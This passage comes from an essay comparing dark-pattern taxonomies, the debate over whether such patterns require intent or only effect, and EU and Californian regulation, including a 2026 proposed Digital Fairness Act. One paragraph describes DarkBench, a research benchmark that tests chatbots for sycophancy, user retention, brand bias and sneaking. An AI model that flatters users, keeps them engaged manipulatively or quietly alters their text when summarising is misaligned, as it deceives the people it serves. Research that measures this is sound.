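| Trick questions | Interface interference | Misdirection | Interface interference |
| Misdirection | Interface interference | A category of its own | Interface interference |
| Confirmshaming | Interface interference, as "toying with emotion" | Misdirection | Social engineering |
| Privacy Zuckering | Forced action | None | Forced action |
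| Friend spam | Forced action | None | Forced action |

The 2024 ontology keeps eleven of Brignull's twelve names, all except misdirection, while his own site keeps three. The academics had reason to keep more, since they wanted readers to be able to trace each pattern to its origin. The headings that group the patterns have changed more than the names. Disguised ads and forced continuity both moved to different headings between 2018 and 2024, although Colin Gray led both projects.

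### Roach motel in three schemes

The postage company Stamps.com made customers call during business hours to close an account, and mentioned this only in its FAQ. In 2018, Gray and colleagues classified the case as a roach motel, a subtype of obstruction, and added that it relied on hidden information, a subtype of interface interference.

In the 2019 scheme, the same case would be "hard to cancel". It would be restrictive because customers have only one way to cancel, and information-hiding because they learn of it late. The underwear seller Savage X disclosed before sign-up that members could cancel only through customer care, so its membership was still "hard to cancel" but not information-hiding.

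The 2024 ontology puts roach motel on its middle level and defines it as a situation where an action is harder to reverse than to take. Stamps.com would fit one of the low-level forms, "immortal accounts", which are difficult or impossible to delete. The definition also covers Tesla's accidental upgrades, which Brignull's current "hard to cancel" leaves out. But the ontology also lists difficulty cancelling among the effects of forced continuity. A subscription that is hard to cancel therefore belongs under both obstruction and forced action, which blurs the useful distinction between customers who forget to leave and those who cannot.

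### A rival map and a complaint about method

Lewis and Vassileva (2024), in *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies*, merged the existing lists into a network instead of a hierarchy. They hoped the network would lead to warning symbols for software, like the international labels for hazardous chemicals. Each point in the network is a pattern, with an arrow to any other pattern it uses. They used software to find communities, or groups of closely linked patterns, then merged near-duplicates and repeated the process. Of the ten communities that resulted, trick questions are in one about consent, price comparison prevention is in one about hidden information, and confirmshaming is in one about emotions.

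A network handles overlap well, since a pattern can have arrows to several others. But the number of communities in this one varied from run to run, so the researchers ran the software five times and used the most frequent result. One of the ten communities consists mainly of leftovers from a single privacy taxonomy. Researchers also disagree on the total number of patterns. In *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) arrived at 68 types, including four they added after reading 37 more papers. The eight detection tools they examined could identify only 31 of the 68.

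Lewis and Vassileva also criticised Brignull's original list. They called it a seminal work but wrote that it lacked scientific rigour and that he had drawn it from personal observation and reports without documenting a method. Brignull had largely conceded this the year before in Deceptive Patterns, where he described the list as a call to action. That defence is fair for names he chose for a publicity campaign, but it is weaker now that regulators have copied several of them into official reports. Better-documented schemes also drew on his types. The 2018 team used them for its first round of sorting, and the 2019 team used them as a guide to what to look for.

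### Patterns that are not on the screen

An investigator could capture most of these types in a screenshot. Brignull considered harder cases in *Chapter 32* of his 2023 book, which is on deceptive.design. One is AI tools that generate interfaces from written requests. If the training data includes many websites with deceptive patterns, a junior designer who asks for a cookie dialog that "encourages opt-in" may unintentionally get a deceptive one. Another is automated testing. Facebook and Google already let advertisers load several versions of an advertisement and have software pick the one with the most clicks. Brignull expected AI to extend this to whole websites, writing and testing its own pages, and thought deceptive patterns would be inevitable without ethical or legal limits.

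He also describes hypernudging, in which a system learns which kinds of persuasion work on a particular person and uses them. Someone who responds to time pressure would see more countdowns, and someone who has difficulty with numbers might see more complicated discounts. Brignull cites an experiment by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues as evidence that such tailoring works. Among its hundreds of participants, text messages matched to each person's susceptibilities reduced snacking more than other messages did. However, the participants were trying to snack less and had signed up for a dieting activity, so the experiment does not show that tailoring would work as well against people's own aims.

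In 2023, the legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos proposed that investigators place deceptive patterns on a spectrum of visibility, with tiers called visible, darker and darkest. Brignull divides the spectrum into five levels. The first covers patterns anyone can see, such as confirmshaming and nagging. The second includes sneaking and misdirection, which an investigator can find by looking carefully at the pages. The third includes questionnaires that lead people to different offers depending on their answers, which an investigator has to run repeatedly and map in a flow chart. The fourth covers conventional recommendation algorithms, for which an investigator would need the source code, though the same input always gives the same result. The fifth covers AI systems that learn from users. These may not give the same result for the same input, and the company itself may be unable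 to explain what a given customer saw.

This spectrum sorts patterns by how hard they are to detect, so it can be used alongside the other taxonomies. A false stock figure is fake scarcity whether a shop typed it into the page or an algorithm chose it for one customer. Leiser (2025), in *Dark patterns, deceptive design, and the law*, likewise extends the subject from interfaces to the systems behind them and to profiling with AI.

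A chatbot can also mislead people through its answers, whatever its interface looks like. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for this with 660 prompts in six categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and sneaking. Only sneaking is also on Brignull's list, and here it means that the chatbot changes the meaning of a user's text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it. The researchers acknowledged that how they chose and defined the categories might reflect their own perspectives, and warned that someone could use the prompts to train a more manipulative chatbot.

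## Does a deceptive pattern require intent?

A design is a deceptive pattern under the intent test only if someone meant it to trick users, and under the effect test if it substantially impairs users' choices, whatever its makers meant. If a junior designer gets a misleading cookie dialog from an AI tool and doesn't notice the problem, the dialog is not a deceptive pattern under the intent test, because the designer did not mean to trick anyone. It probably is one under the effect test, because people who use it will still agree to things they did not want. Brignull started close to the intent test and has since moved most of the way to the effect test, though he has never formally adopted either.

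### From "carefully crafted" to "profitable accidents"

In his early definition, Brignull wrote that deceptive patterns, unlike antipatterns, were "not mistakes" but "carefully crafted", which, taken literally, rules out accidents. His site also said more cautiously that a deceptive pattern "appears to have been carefully crafted" to trick users. The caution made sense because the people sending in screenshots could see the finished page but not the discussions behind it.

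In his 2011 List Apart essay, Brignull accepted that some businesses arrive at deceptive designs "by mistake or misadventure" and then get used to the money. No manager, he wrote, wants to be responsible for website improvements that make profits fall overnight. He also thought that a company's reaction to public exposure revealed a lot about its real intentions. Together, these remarks suggest that an accidental pattern can become deliberate once the firm knows what its page does and keeps it anyway.

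In deceptive.design's *A primer on design industry terminology*, the first chapter of his 2023 book, Brignull goes further and calls some deceptive patterns "just profitable accidents". His example is a subscription offer that fails to explain the continuing charges because the writer was careless. Revenue rises and the business comes to rely on it, perhaps without anyone there understanding why it rose. Brignull still calls this a deceptive pattern, but intent matters to him when he considers who is responsible. He advises lawyers that a product manager, the person in charge of an app or feature, should know why a pattern exists and how much money it makes, which is useful when deciding whom to subpoena.

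Brignull comes closest to the effect test in deceptive.design's *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation*, another chapter of the book. He suggests that if a design harms users, an investigator can start from the harm and work backwards to the causes. He admits that this is little help to designers who want to avoid harm. He advises them to research the likely outcomes and fix any bad ones, since good intentions are no excuse. He does not think there is a single line between persuasion and manipulation.

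The Hall of Shame, the collection of named examples on Brignull's website, now carries a disclaimer that the examples are not findings of intent. This is prudent for a site that names companies, and it means a design can appear there without proof of what its makers wanted.

### The case for intent

Bad design is common, and most of it is not a trick. A customer may miss a charge because a company hid it, or because an inexperienced designer used pale grey text for everything on the page. The customer loses the same amount either way, but the inexperienced designer will probably fix the page when someone points out the problem. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, presented at a conference in November 2025 and published in April 2026, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää object that if definitions leave out intent altogether, the difference between deceptive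 patterns and antipatterns becomes unclear.

Intent also matters for blame. Brignull set up his site to embarrass companies, and it is unfair to accuse a company of trickery over an honest mistake. His contributors seem to have understood this. They listed the Twitter app Twifficiency under friend spam but asked readers to go easy on its developer. In effect, they classified the design by what it did and judged the developer by what he had meant to do, which seems sensible.

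However, it is often unclear whose intent should count. Havinen and colleagues examined four of the most cited articles that classify deceptive patterns, including the taxonomies by Gray's team (2018) and Mathur's team (2019). All four attributed malicious intent to designers in some way, but Havinen's team found little evidence behind such claims in the wider literature. For example, one workshop description cited three studies for its claim that designers create deceptive patterns intentionally, but none of the three had examined designers' intentions.

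The review lists three reasons designers might knowingly use a deceptive pattern: malice, a compromise they consider not too bad, or pressure from a client or employer. It also lists six ways one might arise unintentionally. Designers may lack skill, know too little about psychology or fail to see the ethical consequences. They may also be trying to help users, make a mistake, or produce a reasonable design that some people misread. There is some evidence for the innocent explanations. When Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues asked designers about privacy-related deceptive patterns, they could name several non-malicious purposes, such as improving the user experience.

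The intent test is especially hard to apply when designers are under pressure from managers. A manager may set a target for sign-ups and never look at the form, while a designer who dislikes the form builds it to meet the target. Neither quite wants to trick anyone, but the company has still produced a trick. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz faced a related difficulty in their 2021 article *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They defined deceptive patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", but also accepted that such patterns can arise by accident.

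### The case for effect

The practical argument for the effect test is that outsiders can seldom prove intent. A researcher can see that a cancellation link is missing but not why, and the company can always say it left the link out by mistake. An investigator with legal powers might find the reason in internal emails, but users and researchers can't demand to see them.

A/B testing creates a deeper problem because it can select a misleading design that nobody planned. Suppose a team writes ten versions of a sign-up form in good faith, and one contains an ambiguous sentence. That version can win the test because some people sign up without meaning to, even if nobody on the team notices the ambiguity. In 2011 Brignull worried that careless testing was making the web "evolve toward dark patterns". The comparison is apt because evolution also produces effective deception without a designer.

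A supporter of the intent test could fairly reply that the team becomes responsible once it finds out why the form won, but the team has little reason to find out. Under a strict intent test, companies would therefore benefit from not investigating their own results, and two identical forms could be judged differently because only one company had looked into why its form won.

The company's motive makes no difference to the user, who loses the same money on an unwanted subscription whether the company meant to trick them or was careless. Gray and colleagues took this view in their 2024 ontology, which sets the designer's intent aside. Havinen and colleagues complain that the definition came without evidence or further discussion. That criticism seems a little harsh, because setting intent aside is a decision about what to count as a deceptive pattern, which doesn't require evidence about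 what designers are thinking.

### If every design affects choice

The main objection to the effect test is that it seems to cover every interface. Each one has a choice architecture, meaning a way of arranging and presenting options. Any arrangement influences what people choose, so if influence were enough, every menu would be a deceptive pattern.

One reply is to count a design as deceptive only if it substantially impairs choice. This excludes trivial effects, such as a slight preference for the first item on a list, and the occasional user who misreads a clear page. But "substantially" is vague, and a threshold does not separate manipulation from good persuasion, which can also have large effects. Brignull quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on this point. Warning a driver about an imminent crash completely changes the driver's behaviour, but nobody would call it manipulation. The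 relevant effect is therefore damage to the user's decision-making, such as a false belief or a refusal that takes too much effort, and a change in the outcome is only a sign that such damage may have occurred.

Another reply is to compare the design with a neutral version. Brignull's 2011 essay allows this comparison because it sets his confusing pair of marketing checkboxes beside two forms he considered honest. One had clearly labelled opt-in boxes, and the other had no default and required users to answer before continuing.

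Brignull gave no figures, but suppose that 1,000 people see each form, and that the compulsory question gets 200 acceptances, the opt-in boxes 120 and the confusing boxes 350. The confusing boxes get 150 more permissions than the compulsory question, most of them probably by mistake. The opt-in boxes also change the result, because they miss 80 people who would have said yes if asked directly. But they are not a deceptive pattern, because people who overlook them give no permission and can sign up later. The comparison therefore has to consider who is harmed by a mistake as well as how much the numbers change.

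Luguri and Strahilevitz ran experiments on the same principle, comparing how many people accepted an offer through a plain interface and through manipulative ones. Such experiments can measure an effect without any information about motive. They work best when the neutral version is obvious. For confirmshaming, it is the same pop-up with a plain "No thanks" button, and for a subscription that is hard to cancel, it is a cancellation process about as short as the sign-up. A neutral social media feed is much harder to define, so addictive design is difficult to judge this way.

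Researchers also disagree about what a bad effect is. Mathur and others reviewed existing definitions in 2021 and found that some concerned the interface's features, and others its effect on users, the designer's role, or the balance of benefit and harm. They also treated harm to a person's welfare and harm to their autonomy as separate grounds for objecting to a design. The distinction matters when a trick benefits the user. Travellers who overlook a pre-ticked insurance box and then lose their luggage may be glad of the policy, even though they did not choose it. The airline's design would then pass a test based on financial harm but fail one based on autonomy.

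### Three free trials

In 2011, Brignull placed three free trials on a scale from honest to deceptive, and they are useful for comparing the two tests.

| Trial | What the customer was told | Intent test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's MobileMe | Clear terms, and an email seven days before the charge | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| A DVD rental firm | Clear terms, but no reminder | Depends on why the firm sent no reminder | Depends on how many customers forgot |
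| A credit-rating service | A first line implying that the card was only for an identity check, with the monthly charge disclosed at the end | Deceptive, if the wording was deliberate | Deceptive, if many people stopped reading early |

The tests give the same result for MobileMe and, in practice, for the credit-rating service. Brignull was sure that the service had deliberately written its text to mislead. He had no inside information, but his inference is reasonable. The best evidence of intent is the effect of the sentence order, which suits the company so well. People tend to stop reading partway through a text, so many would have read the reassuring line and missed the charge.

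The DVD firm is a harder case. Brignull was confident that reminders reduce the number of people who go on to pay, and the firm presumably knew this too. But it may have left reminders out only because it could not afford the trial otherwise. If so, it expected some customers to forget, but that was not its aim. The intent test then gives no clear answer unless it also covers results that a company foresees and accepts.

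The effect test at least shows what to measure. If, to use made-up numbers again, 400 of every 1,000 trial customers would pay after a reminder and 520 pay without one, then about 120 are paying because nobody reminded them. People could still disagree about whether 120 is substantial. The firm's thin margins would explain its decision but would not reduce that number. On balance, the effect test handles this case better because it replaces an argument about motives with one about a quantity the firm could measure.

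### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly defined deceptive patterns by effect rather than intent. California's privacy act defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. Havinen and colleagues quote Californian wording from 2022 that applied "regardless of a business's intent", but the regulations that took effect in 2023 treat intent as one factor to consider, though not a decisive one. Under these regulations, an interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix it. This is close to Brignull's view that a company's response to exposure is revealing.

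In the EU, a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Digital Services Act describes practices that distort or impair people's choices "on purpose or in effect", so a practice can qualify without intent. But the act's rule on interfaces applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Many of Brignull's classic examples would fall outside the rule. An airline selling its own tickets, for instance, is not a platform.

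On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a much wider ban in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. Article 10 would stop any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour materially. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles the Digital Services Act's but covers every trader with an online interface. A regulator would not have to prove intent, or that anyone had already suffered, because a likely effect would be enough.

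The proposal also has a blacklist of designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) put the number at ten. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, names three that are also on Brignull's current list: false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Other articles of the proposal cover several more of his types.

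| Brignull's current type | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Fake scarcity | Blacklist: false low-stock claims |
| Preselection | Blacklist: pre-ticked add-ons |
| Nagging | Blacklist: nagging pop-ups |
| Hidden subscription | Separate rules: a free trial becomes a paid plan only if the customer actively accepts, and renewals come with reminders |
| Hard to cancel | Separate rule: customers can cancel online in a few clicks |
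| Currency confusion | Separate rule: games show the real-money value of items |
| Addictive design | Separate rule: users can switch the features off |

The pre-ticked add-ons also include Brignull's old "sneak into basket" type, at least when a pre-ticked box adds the extra item. Any of his types that are neither on the blacklist nor covered by their own article would fall under the general ban, and a regulator would have to argue their likely effects case by case.

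Neither test applies to a blacklisted design. A shop that falsely claims to have three pairs of shoes left breaks the rule even if it made an honest mistake and no customer was swayed. The regulator only has to show that the design fits the description, so precise categories matter far more than they did when Brignull was choosing names for a publicity campaign. The Commission could add new digital designs to the list without going back to legislators. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets.

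For addictive features, the proposal uses a standard between the two tests. According to Stanciuc, users must be able to turn off features that the service designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. A company could therefore be liable for compulsion it never intended, but not for an effect that nobody could have predicted. The same standard would fit the DVD firm's case well, since the firm could easily have foreseen that people would forget. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, the German journalist Meineck (2026) argues that the proposal as a whole is too soft and treats addictive mechanisms too gently.

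The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. If the rule on free trials survives, it will be stricter than either test. The law professor Christoph Busch explains in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that customers would get a reminder when a free trial ends and would owe money only if they then expressly agreed to continue. All three of Brignull's trials would break this rule, including MobileMe, which sent a reminder but then charged anyone who did nothing. Busch approves of the rule but points out that it covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the first month.
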